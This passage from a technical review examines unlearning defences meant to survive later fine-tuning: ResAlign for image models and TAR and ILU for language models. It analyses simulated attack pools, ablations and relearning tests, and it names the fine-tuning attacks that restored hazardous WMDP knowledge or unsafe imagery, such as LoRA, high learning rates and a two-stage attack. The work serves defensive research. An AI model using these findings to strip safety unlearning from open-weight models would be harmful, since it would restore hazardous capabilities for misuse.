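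Resisting the entire simulated run doesn't guarantee that a model will resist later attacks either. In a separate experiment, Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to preserve a model's refusal of harmful requests, with a preference loss that favours refusals over harmful answers as the outer loss. By the end of training, the model preferred refusals at nearly every simulated step. But after real fine-tuning on a different harmful dataset, attacks succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary refusal-trained model.

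The outer loss also affects legitimate users. When a model is trained towards maximum entropy after an attack, attacking it tends to remove its general abilities along with the hazardous ones. Tamirisa and colleagues regard that as the attacker's problem, but acknowledge that a legitimate user whose data happen to include forget-set material could also end up with a poor model. Meta-Unlearning carries a similar risk by design, since fine-tuning on the forgotten concept is meant to damage related benign concepts.

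Longer simulations helped TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions with inner runs of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and attacked each for 1,000 steps. The attacker's loss plateaued before dropping, and longer inner runs made the plateau higher and longer. Meta-Unlearning showed the opposite pattern over a much smaller range. Raising $M$ from 1 to 5 improved ordinary image quality but increased the nudity score after malicious fine-tuning from 26.8 to 32.4. More simulated steps therefore don't always improve robustness, and their effect seems to depend on the outer loss and on how the method differentiates through the run.

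## Training against many fine-tuning configurations instead of one

Even a long simulated run with an accurate derivative represents only one way of fine-tuning a model, and users will choose other data, optimisers and learning rates. The obvious remedy is to vary the simulated runs, hoping that robustness to many configurations carries over to unseen ones. Li, Gu and colleagues did this with ResAlign, as did Tamirisa and colleagues with TAR, over a much narrower range of settings.

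### Measuring overfitting to a proxy configuration

Let $H$ be a measure of harm, such as the IP of an image model or a language model's accuracy on WMDP. The harm regained under a configuration $C$ is $H(A(\theta,C))-H(\theta)$. If $P$ is the set of simulated configurations and $Q$ a set of held-out ones, overfitting to $P$ is the gap between the average harm regained under $Q$ and under $P$:

$$G(\theta)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{C\in Q}H(A(\theta,C))-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{C\in P}H(A(\theta,C)).$$

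The starting harm $H(\theta)$ cancels, because both averages concern the same model.

A model that regains all the unlearned knowledge under every configuration has almost no gap, so a small gap doesn't show that unlearning is robust. A large gap doesn't prove overfitting either, because the held-out configuration may restore more of the knowledge in any model. For a single held-out configuration, a better test is to compare the model with one that trained on that configuration.

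Li, Gu and colleagues ran an experiment that allows both comparisons. They trained three versions of ResAlign, which simulated only full-parameter fine-tuning, only LoRA, or both. They then fine-tuned each version in four ways, including two that none of the versions had simulated, LyCORIS and SVDiff. LyCORIS is a family of methods related to LoRA, and SVDiff decomposes each weight matrix and trains only its singular values. The table gives the IP after fine-tuning.

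| Simulated during unlearning | Full-parameter | LoRA | LyCORIS | SVDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter only | 0.028 | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.043 |
| LoRA only | 0.096 | 0.045 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Both | 0.030 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.036 |

After LoRA fine-tuning, the version trained against full-parameter fine-tuning had an IP of 0.084, compared with 0.045 for the version trained against LoRA. The failure was larger in the other direction. After full-parameter fine-tuning, the LoRA version had an IP of 0.096, compared with 0.028 for the full-parameter version. Simulating both kinds of fine-tuning during training nearly removed these failures, and the resulting IP was at most 0.006 higher than the specialised version's in each case. Averaged over LyCORIS and SVDiff, the gap $G$ was about 0.031 for the full-parameter version, 0.013 for the LoRA version and 0.005 for the version that simulated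 both.

The gains on the two held-out methods are less certain. The IP test uses 931 prompts, so with one image per prompt the sampling error of a single run is about 0.007 at an IP of 0.05. The improvement from 0.043 to 0.036 on SVDiff could therefore be due to chance. The failures between LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning are too large to be due to chance. Li, Gu and colleagues also label the two specialised versions "without meta-learning", so they may also have been trained with less variety in learning rate and number of steps. If so, the table overstates the effect of the fine-tuning method alone.

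Similarity between methods predicted transfer poorly. LyCORIS and LoRA have similar structures, but the LoRA version did barely better on LyCORIS than the full-parameter version.

### How ResAlign samples configurations

At each outer step, ResAlign's program does the following:

1. It computes the gradients of the harmful loss and the retain loss at the current weights.
2. It draws a batch of fine-tuning data and a random configuration from a fixed pool.
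3. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on that data with that configuration.
4. It computes the hypergradient from the copy's final weights.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has $J$ hypergradients, averages them and updates the original weights.

If $h_j$ is the hypergradient from the $j$-th simulated run, the update follows the direction

$$g=(1-\beta)\nabla L_h(\theta)+\alpha\nabla R(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}h_j.$$

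The pool consists of these choices:

- a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-6}$
- 5, 10, 20 or 30 steps
- the plain denoising loss or the prior-preserving one
- SGD or Adam
- full-parameter fine-tuning or LoRA

This gives 96 combinations, but Li, Gu and colleagues leave out some that destabilise training, such as high learning rates over many steps. They do not list the ones they left out, but their example suggests that these are mostly the runs that move the weights furthest.

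The simulated data come from 100 prompts, each with a generated image. Li, Gu and colleagues drew the prompts from DiffusionDB, from a collection of unsafe prompts called NSFW-56k, and from the prompts they use for the harmful loss. ResAlign is therefore trained on data from DiffusionDB, one of its two main test sources, although the researchers checked that no example appears in both training and testing. The simulated fine-tuning sometimes uses unsafe images, so it covers some deliberate relearning as well as benign fine-tuning.

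Increasing $J$ improves robustness. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, the IP was 0.092 with one simulated run per update, 0.068 with three and 0.054 with five. Training took 43.5, 58.2 and 73.9 minutes respectively. The main experiments seem to use three runs, since their IP and training time match those figures.

Li, Gu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better estimate of the hypergradient and to less overfitting. The first explanation is easier to defend, because the program draws new configurations at every outer step, so even with $J=1$ training covers much of the pool. Averaging over more runs makes each update less noisy but adds no new kinds of fine-tuning. They call the gain from increasing three runs to five marginal, but it cut the remaining IP by a fifth, so five might have been the better default.

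### How much the variety contributed

An ablation adds ResAlign's components one at a time and measures IP after fine-tuning on DreamBench++.

| Components | IP | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.2266 | |
| Hypergradient | 0.1826 | 19% |
| Hypergradient and varied data | 0.0322 | 82% |
| Hypergradient, varied data and varied configurations | 0.0186 | 42% |

Varied data produced 0.150 of the total gain of 0.208. Varied configurations then removed 42% of what was left, but this was only 0.014 in absolute terms. FID, a measure of distance between generated and real images, stayed between 18.1 and 18.4 throughout, so the quality of ordinary images did not decline.

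This division depends on the order of the rows. Varied configurations came last, when there was little harm left to remove. They might have removed much more if they had come first, but no row combines them with fixed data.

The ablation is also a weak test of whether varied configurations help, because every row uses the default test, full-parameter fine-tuning with AdamW. Training against LoRA or SGD could make a large difference when someone fine-tunes with those methods, yet barely change the results here. The comparison of full-parameter and LoRA versions measures cross-configuration generalisation more directly, and it showed much larger differences.

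It is also unclear why varied data helped so much. The varied set mixes ordinary prompts with unsafe ones, so the benefit could come from the variety or from training against harmful examples. An experiment with equally varied but entirely benign data would distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues, who train language models to be insensitive to unrelated fine-tuning data, found that a single dataset was enough for their method, so varied data may not always be necessary.

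### Comparison with fixed simulations

The full ResAlign model had an IP of 0.001 before fine-tuning, 0.019 after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 0.069 after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. IMMA and Meta-Unlearning, which Li, Gu and colleagues describe as using fixed data and a fixed configuration, had IPs between 0.075 and 0.152 after the same fine-tuning. Although ResAlign trains against varied configurations, it took 58 minutes to train, compared with 725 for Meta-Unlearning.

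Simulating a single kind of fine-tuning gave IMMA and Meta-Unlearning no visible advantage over RECE, a concept-erasure method that simulates none. RECE reached an IP of 0.074 after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 0.116 after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. It matched IMMA on the first dataset and beat it on the second, and it beat Meta-Unlearning on both. The comparison may be unfair to IMMA, which was built for a different purpose.

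A second detector shows a smaller advantage for ResAlign. It marked 5.5% of ResAlign's images as unsafe after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, compared with 8.2% of ESD's, whereas ResAlign's IP was less than a third of ESD's. The second test has only 200 prompts, but the choice of measure affects how large the benefit appears.

### ResAlign outside its pool

Li, Gu and colleagues tested many other configurations. The first row below is their default full-parameter test, and the others use LoRA. The rows are ordered from most to least similar to the simulated runs, though it is hard to tell where the schedule in the last row belongs in that order.

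| Test | Relation to the pool | IP, DreamBench++ | IP, DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter, AdamW, $10^{-5}$, 200 steps | longer run | 0.019 | 0.069 |
| $10^{-5}$ | sampled rate | 0.001 | 0.069 |
| $10^{-4}$ | sampled rate | 0.004 | 0.043 |
| AdamW | near relative of Adam | 0.003 | 0.048 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | between sampled rates | 0.002 | 0.044 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | between sampled rates | 0.004 | 0.054 |
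| $5\times10^{-4}$ | 5 times the highest rate | 0.002 | 0.053 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 10 times the highest rate | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| Rate falling from $5\times10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ | new schedule, starting far above the range | 0.011 | 0.059 |

On DiffusionDB, the IP shows no trend as the learning rate moves outside the sampled range. On DreamBench++, it rises at $10^{-3}$, but only to its level in the default test. These results are encouraging, and the highest rate is well outside the sampled range.

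The longer runs are less of an extrapolation than their step counts suggest. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the learning rate times the number of steps approximately limits how far a weight can move. For the default test, this limit is $200\times10^{-5}=0.002$, the same as for a simulated run of 20 steps at $10^{-4}$, if the pool kept that combination. Li, Gu and colleagues also report consistently low IP for up to 500 steps, where the limit is 0.005. That exceeds the limit for any run in the pool, but by less than the factor of 17 between the step counts.

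AdamW is also not really a new optimiser, because it differs from Adam only in how it shrinks the weights towards zero. With SGD, which the pool includes, IP stayed at 0.0004 and 0.012. SGD is probably an easy test, because at such low learning rates it may barely change the model.

Four tests used methods designed to teach a model a particular subject or style. Each ended with an IP of 0.005 or less:

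- DreamBooth with five photographs of a dog: 0.002
- CustomDiffusion with paintings from ArtBench: 0.001
- LoRA with pictures of Pokémon: 0.003
- SVDiff with faces from VGGFace2-HQ: 0.005

The first and third are close to the pool, which includes LoRA and DreamBooth's prior-preserving loss. CustomDiffusion and SVDiff are truly held out. The model also learned its new subjects almost as well as the original Stable Diffusion did, so the low IP doesn't come from blocking all further learning.

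These tests cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the data, since each method appears with only one dataset. The rest of the configuration matters a lot. In the earlier comparison, SVDiff left an IP of 0.036 in the version that simulated both full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA, seven times the value after training on faces. More importantly, these four tests compare ResAlign only with the original Stable Diffusion, which had not undergone unlearning. ESD's unlearning might also have survived fine-tuning on five photographs of a dog. The tests of other learning rates and optimisers have no comparison model.

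The IP values reported after LoRA fine-tuning with Adam may reflect a copying error. The value on DreamBench++ is 0.0014, the same as before any fine-tuning, and the value on DiffusionDB is 0.0687, the same as after full-parameter fine-tuning on that dataset. The matches could be coincidence, but it would be strange for such mild training to change nothing on one dataset and as much as full-parameter training does on the other.

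Li, Gu and colleagues also applied ResAlign to Stable Diffusion 2.0, SDXL and two community models, AnythingXL and PonyDiffusion. After LoRA fine-tuning, IP ranged from 0.031 to 0.062 on DreamBench++ and from 0.059 to 0.087 on DiffusionDB. They repeated the unlearning for each model, so these results show that the method works on other models but are not evidence that robustness carries over to new configurations.

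IP rose for every method when the researchers replaced part of the benign data with sexually explicit images. Most baselines approached the original model's IP once a fifth or more of the images were unsafe, while ResAlign stayed well below it. When the researchers fine-tuned on only explicit images, using a modified loss that pushed the weights away from their starting point, ResAlign's IP reached 0.24, about two-thirds of the original model's 0.36. The modified loss had little effect on benign data, and the researchers report that ordinary fine-tuning gives similar results. Simulating varied fine-tuning configurations therefore slows deliberate relearning but doesn't prevent it, even though the simulated data included unsafe images.

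The forget loss also contributes to ResAlign's low figures. It uses gradient ascent on unsafe images, so unsafe prompts often produce distorted or mosaic-like pictures, which a nudity detector counts as safe. When Li, Gu and colleagues replaced this loss with ESD's, which steers outputs toward normal images, IP was 0.061 before fine-tuning, 0.082 after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 0.118 after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. They did not measure image quality at the high learning rates, where further damage to the model could also keep IP low.

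### TAR's six simulated attacks

TAR's simulation varies far less. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues simulate six attacks, all of which update every parameter for 64 steps with AdamW and a batch size of 64. The attacks combine two learning rates, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$, with three kinds of data:

- biology text from the Pile, a large public text collection
- synthetic biology text from a dataset called Camel
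- retain data followed by the Pile text, with a random switching point that falls on average two-thirds of the way through

The chemistry and cybersecurity versions use one forget set each and add attacks that train on retain data alone.

The biosecurity tests consist of 26 attacks of 500 steps each, nearly eight times as long as the simulated attacks. They also differ in the following ways.

| Difference from the simulated attacks, apart from length | Number of attacks |
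|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Two-stage attack, as in training or in reverse order | 2 |
| Retain data only | 2 |
| Hazardous biology text that training did not use | 2 |
| Adadelta, Schedule-Free AdamW or SGD with momentum | 6 |
| Learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ | 2 |
| Learning rate that rises over the first 30 steps | 2 |
| Learning rate that repeatedly falls and restarts | 2 |
| Batch size of 32 or 128 | 4 |
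| LoRA | 2 |

The entry for the two-stage attack is vague because Tamirisa and colleagues describe the attack differently in two appendices. In one, the attack uses retain data first, as in training. In the other, it uses forget data for the first 40% of the steps and retain data afterwards.

The table below gives the published results as percentages. "Other subjects" again covers general knowledge outside the restricted field. RMU represents ordinary unlearning. The averages for chemistry and cybersecurity cover 24 attacks.

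| Field | Model | Other subjects, before attack | WMDP, before attack | WMDP, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Original | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | Original | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Original | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
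| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The attacks undid between 75% and 91% of RMU's effect, depending on the field, and at most 22% of TAR's. But TAR also lost a lot of accuracy on other subjects, between 7.5 and 12.6 points. For biosecurity, 7.6 of the 12.6 points came from the initial unlearning step, before any simulated attack. Developers can choose a milder setting. With a quarter of the weight on the simulated attacks, the model kept 62.5% accuracy on other subjects, and WMDP accuracy after attack averaged 39.9%.

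TAR also withstood one test of benign fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts, which raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%. Its WMDP accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The learning rate was $2\times10^{-6}$, a tenth of the lowest simulated rate, so the result is only weak evidence about more forceful benign fine-tuning.

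An average over attacks can hide serious failures, because an attacker needs only one method that works. An average accuracy of 35.2% could result from five of the 26 attacks restoring all of the original accuracy while most of the others restored none. Tamirisa and colleagues report accuracy near chance for nearly all attacks, so a few attacks must account for most of the excess over chance. They also report that TAR's robustness varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning (here, LoRA) and against some learning rates outside the simulated range. They interpret this as sensitivity to the attacks sampled during training.

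These failures are consistent with overfitting, since every simulated attack updated all the parameters at one of two similar learning rates. LoRA is one of the most common ways to fine-tune a large model, but only two of the 26 attacks use it, so they have little effect on the average. Four other attacks, which use Adadelta and SGD, may be too weak at these learning rates to threaten any model.

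No test used a learning rate above $4\times10^{-5}$, the highest rate in training, so the published average does not cover attacks at higher rates. Later re-tests confirm that this is a concern. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that every earlier method it compared failed when the learning rate varied.

After TAR's release, other researchers found that its robustness over 1,000 steps also depended on the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a software library that had overridden their random seeds, so their tests had used only orders that also occurred in training. After they corrected the error, TAR still resisted fine-tuning for about 500 steps under several orders, but the results at 1,000 steps varied. Its earlier stability over 1,000 steps may therefore have been partly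 due to overfitting to the orders used in training.

### Adding the attack that worked

TAR's original simulation did not include the two-stage attack. Tamirisa and colleagues added it after it broke earlier versions of the model. They report the effect on biosecurity accuracy as two averages, one over all 26 attacks and one over the two-stage attacks alone.

| Simulated attacks | All 26 attacks | Two-stage attacks |
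|---|---|---|
| Without the two-stage attack | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| With the two-stage attack | 35.2% | 29.7% |

Training against the added attack fixed the weakness it targeted and also improved robustness to other attacks. If two of the 26 attacks account for the right-hand column, the average over the other 24 fell from about 43.8% to 35.7%. An attack that begins on retain data may start its hazardous phase from different weights, so the outer loop has to protect a larger region. This explanation fits the result, but nobody has tested it directly.

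Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that developers can patch specific weaknesses, and they expect future work to deal with the others easily. One successful patch is weak evidence for this. A developer has to discover each weakness before patching it. If an attacker finds another after the model's release, the developer can no longer change the released model.

Patching also makes the remaining tests less informative. Once an attack is in the simulation, it no longer tests whether the defence generalises to unseen configurations. Tamirisa and colleagues say that they chose many of the 26 attacks early and added others when those broke intermediate versions of TAR. They therefore knew some of TAR's test results while developing it, so even attacks that were never in the simulation may have influenced their choice of loss, weights and training length.

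### The average member or the worst one

ResAlign and TAR both minimise an average over their pools. A developer could instead minimise the harm under the worst member:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{C\in P}\pi(C)\,L_h(A(\theta,C)) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\theta \max_{C\in P} L_h(A(\theta,C)),$$

where $\pi(C)$ is the probability of sampling configuration $C$. The second form belongs to distributionally robust optimisation, which *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) describes as training for the worst data distribution within a prescribed set. *BalDRO* (2026) brings the idea to language-model unlearning, but applies it to the forget examples. It gives most weight to the examples that are hardest to forget and doesn't vary the later fine-tuning.

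Minimizing the average puts less weight on a rare failure than minimizing the worst case does. Suppose nine of ten equally likely configurations leave an IP of 0.02 and the tenth leaves 0.30. The average is only 0.048, and lowering each of the nine by 0.01 improves it as much as lowering the tenth by 0.09. Only lowering the tenth improves the worst case. The worst case is closer to what matters for an open model, because an attacker can look for the tenth configuration.

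Bounding the worst case also protects against a wrong guess about how often users choose each configuration. If no configuration in the pool leaves an IP above 0.05, the average IP can't exceed 0.05 for any mix of those configurations. A low average doesn't give the same protection, because with 96 equally likely configurations, the average IP can be 0.004 even if one of them restores the original model's IP of 0.36 in full.

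However, finding the worst member takes far more compute, because a program would have to simulate all 96 runs at every outer step, while ResAlign simulates about three. It could take the worst of three random runs instead, but those would include the true worst member only about 3% of the time. An extreme configuration that few people would use, perhaps one that also ruins the model's ordinary images, could also dominate training. One compromise would be to sample configurations more often when they have recently restored more harm.

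Both objectives depend only on losses measured inside the pool, so neither accounts for fine-tuning outside it. Suppose a forgotten concept returns once fine-tuning moves the weights further than some distance $r$, and the simulated runs move them by at most 1. Once $r$ exceeds 1, the concept stays absent in every simulated run. The average and worst-case losses are then as low as they can be, so increasing $r$ further improves neither. A real user whose run moves the weights by 1.5 may still bring the concept back.

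Robustness to configurations outside the pool therefore depends on how similarly they change the weights to the simulated runs. AdamW usually produces nearly the same weights as Adam, so it is unsurprising that robustness carries over from one to the other. LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning can produce quite different weights from the same data, and the versions of ResAlign specialised for each transferred poorly to the other.

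Training against the attacker's configuration doesn't guarantee protection either. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) found that image models trained to resist later adaptation lost their protection when the learning rate changed, and that simulating the attacker's learning rate did not restore it.

### Choosing the pool

ResAlign and TAR use hand-written pools of configurations. Li, Gu and colleagues suggest tailoring the pool to the expected use, for example with more faces and lower learning rates for a model that will produce avatars. That could work for a company whose customers all do similar things, but it offers little to a developer who releases the weights to everyone.

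They also tried a wider pool, with more variants of LoRA, LyCORIS and the losses of SVDiff and CustomDiffusion. They tested it with DoRA, a relative of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately. After DoRA fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, IP fell from 0.069 with the original pool to 0.048 with the wider one. They call the result preliminary. Several of the additions are also relatives of LoRA, so the result shows better coverage of LoRA-like methods more than generalisation to new kinds of fine-tuning.

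*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that existing adversarial methods each train against a narrow class of attacks, and leaves open whether a more diverse set would produce more general robustness. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that predefined attacks often miss the variety of real ones, and proposes a competing defence that needs no simulation. ResAlign's results at unsampled learning rates suggest that training on simulated attacks can protect against some configurations outside the training set, but TAR's weakness against LoRA suggests that it can miss others.

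No unlearning method so far appears to select or adapt the pool automatically during training. The closest work from 2026 strengthens the simulated attack instead. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which protects a language model's refusals and, in one analysis, simulates attacks of 300 steps. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which concerns image protection, reports that longer simulated runs follow the direction of later attack updates more closely. However, length is only one part of a configuration, and a longer run with the same optimiser and trainable parameters would not have shown how TAR's model responds to LoRA.

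Tamirisa and colleagues searched by hand for a configuration that restores the forgotten knowledge, added it to the pool, and continued training. An adaptive method could automate this process. The search would need limits on compute and on damage to the model's other abilities, because without them it would soon select unrealistic attacks. It would also have to exclude some kinds of fine-tuning, so that the final test can measure whether the robustness generalises to unseen configurations.

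## Penalising sensitivity to unrelated fine-tuning data

ResAlign and TAR fine-tune copies of the model during unlearning, so their developers have to choose which optimisers, learning rates and numbers of steps to simulate. Wang and colleagues' invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) avoids these choices because it doesn't simulate fine-tuning. Instead, it adds a term to the unlearning loss that measures a kind of sensitivity, at the current weights, to an ordinary dataset such as school mathematics problems.

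### Invariant risk minimisation

The extra term comes from research on classifiers that fail in unfamiliar surroundings. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows are photographed on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the model learns to rely on the colour of the ground and fails on a cow on a beach. Comparing photographs from two countries could reveal the mistake. Grass might appear behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in the other, while shape identifies cows equally well in both.

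Each such source of data is called an environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Here $\Phi$ turns an input into features, $w$ turns the features into a prediction, and $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The colour of the ground violates the constraint, because the best way to use it differs between the two countries.

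The constraint contains a separate training problem for each environment, which makes it hard to enforce. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It treats the whole model as $\Phi$, fixes $w$ at the number 1, and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}.$$

The derivative is zero when multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss. The penalty therefore checks whether 1 is the best multiplier in each environment.

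### How ILU uses the penalty

Wang and colleagues treat a fine-tuning dataset $D_i$ as an environment, and replace the ordinary training loss with the unlearning loss $\ell_u$:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{d}{dw}\ell_i(w\circ\theta;D_i)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}.$$

The unlearning loss can come from NPO or RMU. The default version uses only one dataset, GSM8K. In a language model, $w$ would naturally multiply the logits, which are the scores the model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. If token $j$ has logit $z_j$ and probability $p_j$, and $y$ is the correct token, the derivative for one prediction is $\sum_j p_j z_j - z_y$. A program can compute this from the current model's outputs, without an inner loop.

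The penalty does something different in unlearning than in IRM, where it concerns the same prediction task as the main loss. In ILU, the main loss concerns the forget and retain sets, while the penalty concerns school mathematics. No part of ILU's objective measures whether hazardous knowledge returns after fine-tuning on mathematics, whereas ResAlign's objective measures this kind of return directly.

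### A two-class example

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and let the margin $m$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The model gives the right answer a probability of $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. With the multiplier $w$ included, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-wm})$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ at $w=1$ is $-m\,\sigma(-m)$. At $m=2$, the derivative is $-2\times0.119=-0.238$, and its square is 0.057.

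Fine-tuning lowers the loss by changing the margin, so it follows a different derivative, that of the loss with respect to $m$. The last column gives the size of this derivative, $\sigma(-m)$.

| Margin | Probability of right answer | Derivative with respect to $w$ | Penalty | Pull of fine-tuning on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 1.762 | 3.103 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
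| 1.28 | 0.782 | −0.278 | 0.078 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.238 | 0.057 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.033 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

The penalty is zero for a model that guesses, yet the fine-tuning gradient with respect to its margin is about four times as large as at $m=2$. The penalty is therefore a poor measure of how far fine-tuning would move the model. In a linear model, this happens because the derivative with respect to $w$ is $v^\top\nabla R(v)$, where $v$ is the weight vector, so the penalty constrains the gradient only along $v$.

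The penalty is also near zero for a model that is right and very confident. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) notes that IRMv1's penalty vanishes as the margin grows, and that it cannot distinguish between models that fit the training data perfectly. Minimising the penalty alone would push margins below 1.28 towards guessing and those above 1.28 towards certainty. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the ordinary loss to rule out models that always output zero. ILU does not include that loss on GSM8K, so only the retain loss, computed on general text, discourages guessing on GSM8K.

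Over a whole dataset, the penalty squares the average derivative, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If every answer has a margin of 2 or −2, the average is zero when the model is right 88.1% of the time, which is also the confidence it assigns to its answers. The penalty therefore constrains the model's overall confidence on the dataset. It doesn't require the model to answer correctly or prevent its weights from changing.

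### Results under benign fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues measure forgetting by forget quality, the share of WMDP's biology questions that a model answers wrongly. A model that guesses would score about 0.75. Their main measure, robust accuracy, averages forget quality a quarter of the way through a fine-tuning run, halfway through and at the end. Despite its name, a higher robust accuracy means the model gets more hazardous questions wrong.

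The table gives their results for Zephyr-7B. Robust accuracy and new-task accuracy are averages over the six fine-tuning tasks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | Forget quality before | Robust accuracy | MMLU before (%) | New-task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.36 | 0.37 | 58.2 | 82.5 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 57.5 | 82.4 |
| RMU + ILU, one dataset | 0.68 | 0.65 | 57.6 | 82.3 |
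| RMU + ILU, three datasets | 0.67 | 0.64 | 57.4 | 81.9 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 56.7 | 80.3 |
| NPO + ILU, one dataset | 0.56 | 0.56 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| NPO + ILU, three datasets | 0.53 | 0.52 | 51.7 | 81.0 |

ILU improves RMU greatly, raising the share of its effect that survives fine-tuning from about a fifth to about nine-tenths. The improvement with NPO, from 0.47 to 0.56, is less impressive because the ILU version started 0.04 higher and still answered 44% of the hazardous questions correctly. Both ILU versions learned the new tasks about as well as the models without ILU, so ILU's robustness doesn't come from blocking further training.

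On MUSE, ILU almost eliminated verbatim recall. Its score on the news articles was at most 2.07 after fine-tuning on any of the six tasks, including WinoGrande, which had almost completely undone NPO's unlearning. However, the ILU model learned WinoGrande less well than the NPO model did (59% accuracy, compared with 67%), so weaker fine-tuning may explain part of the difference. ILU was less effective at preventing the model from answering questions about the text it was meant to forget. On the Harry Potter novels, its question-answering score rose from 0 to between 14 and 31 after fine-tuning, though it stayed below NPO's on every task. On the news articles, ILU's score was 47 even before fine-tuning, worse than NPO's 41.

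On both sets of texts, ILU's question-answering scores were highest after fine-tuning on GSM8K, the only dataset in its penalty. On WMDP, GSM8K was also among the tasks that the RMU version protected against less well. ILU therefore shows no sign of overfitting to its proxy dataset. But if ILU worked by making the model insensitive to GSM8K, it should have protected best against fine-tuning on that dataset.

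The sample outputs make it unclear what the WMDP scores measure. After fine-tuning, the ILU model continued a passage on the history of mRNA vaccines with repeated fragments of code-like text. Wang and colleagues count this as successful unlearning, but a user would probably consider it damage. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a later benchmark from the same group, that multiple-choice tests can hide such over-forgetting and often overstate the success of unlearning.

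### Relearning and training time

Deliberate relearning is a harder test for ILU because ILU's penalty uses no forget data. Wang and colleagues also ran their relearning test, one pass over 60 forget-set examples, on ILU and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains the model so that small changes to its weights don't undo the forgetting. The table gives forget quality.

| Method | Before relearning | After relearning | Drop |
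|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| NPO + ILU | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| NPO + SAM | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| RMU + ILU | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| RMU + SAM | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

ILU more than halved the damage, but SAM did better with both unlearning methods. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SAM's use of prior information about the attack, which is plausible because SAM uses the forget loss to choose its weight changes. They did not test SAM against benign fine-tuning, so their experiments cannot show which method is better at the task they designed ILU for.

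A later paper, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), reports that SAM's improvements vary between settings and often make the model less useful in general. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) proposes recording the updates from multistep relearning and training the model to suppress the forgotten answers after those updates. Combined with NPO, this method beat SAM on resistance to recovery, retained knowledge and the learning of new tasks. This suggests that running the fine-tuning can provide information that small weight changes do not.

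A method's ranking can also depend on the kind of fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues found that methods such as NPO generally resist relearning better, while methods such as RMU resist unrelated fine-tuning better. Wang and colleagues found the same for relearning but the opposite for unrelated fine-tuning, where RMU lost 0.26 and NPO only 0.05. The difference may be due to the models, since Fan and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Wang and colleagues used Zephyr-7B.

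ILU's clearest advantage over TAR is speed. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy under the same six benign tasks.

| Method | Forget quality before | Robust accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.61 | 15 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.72 | 0.64 | 21 |
| TAR | 0.72 | 0.70 | 7,442 |
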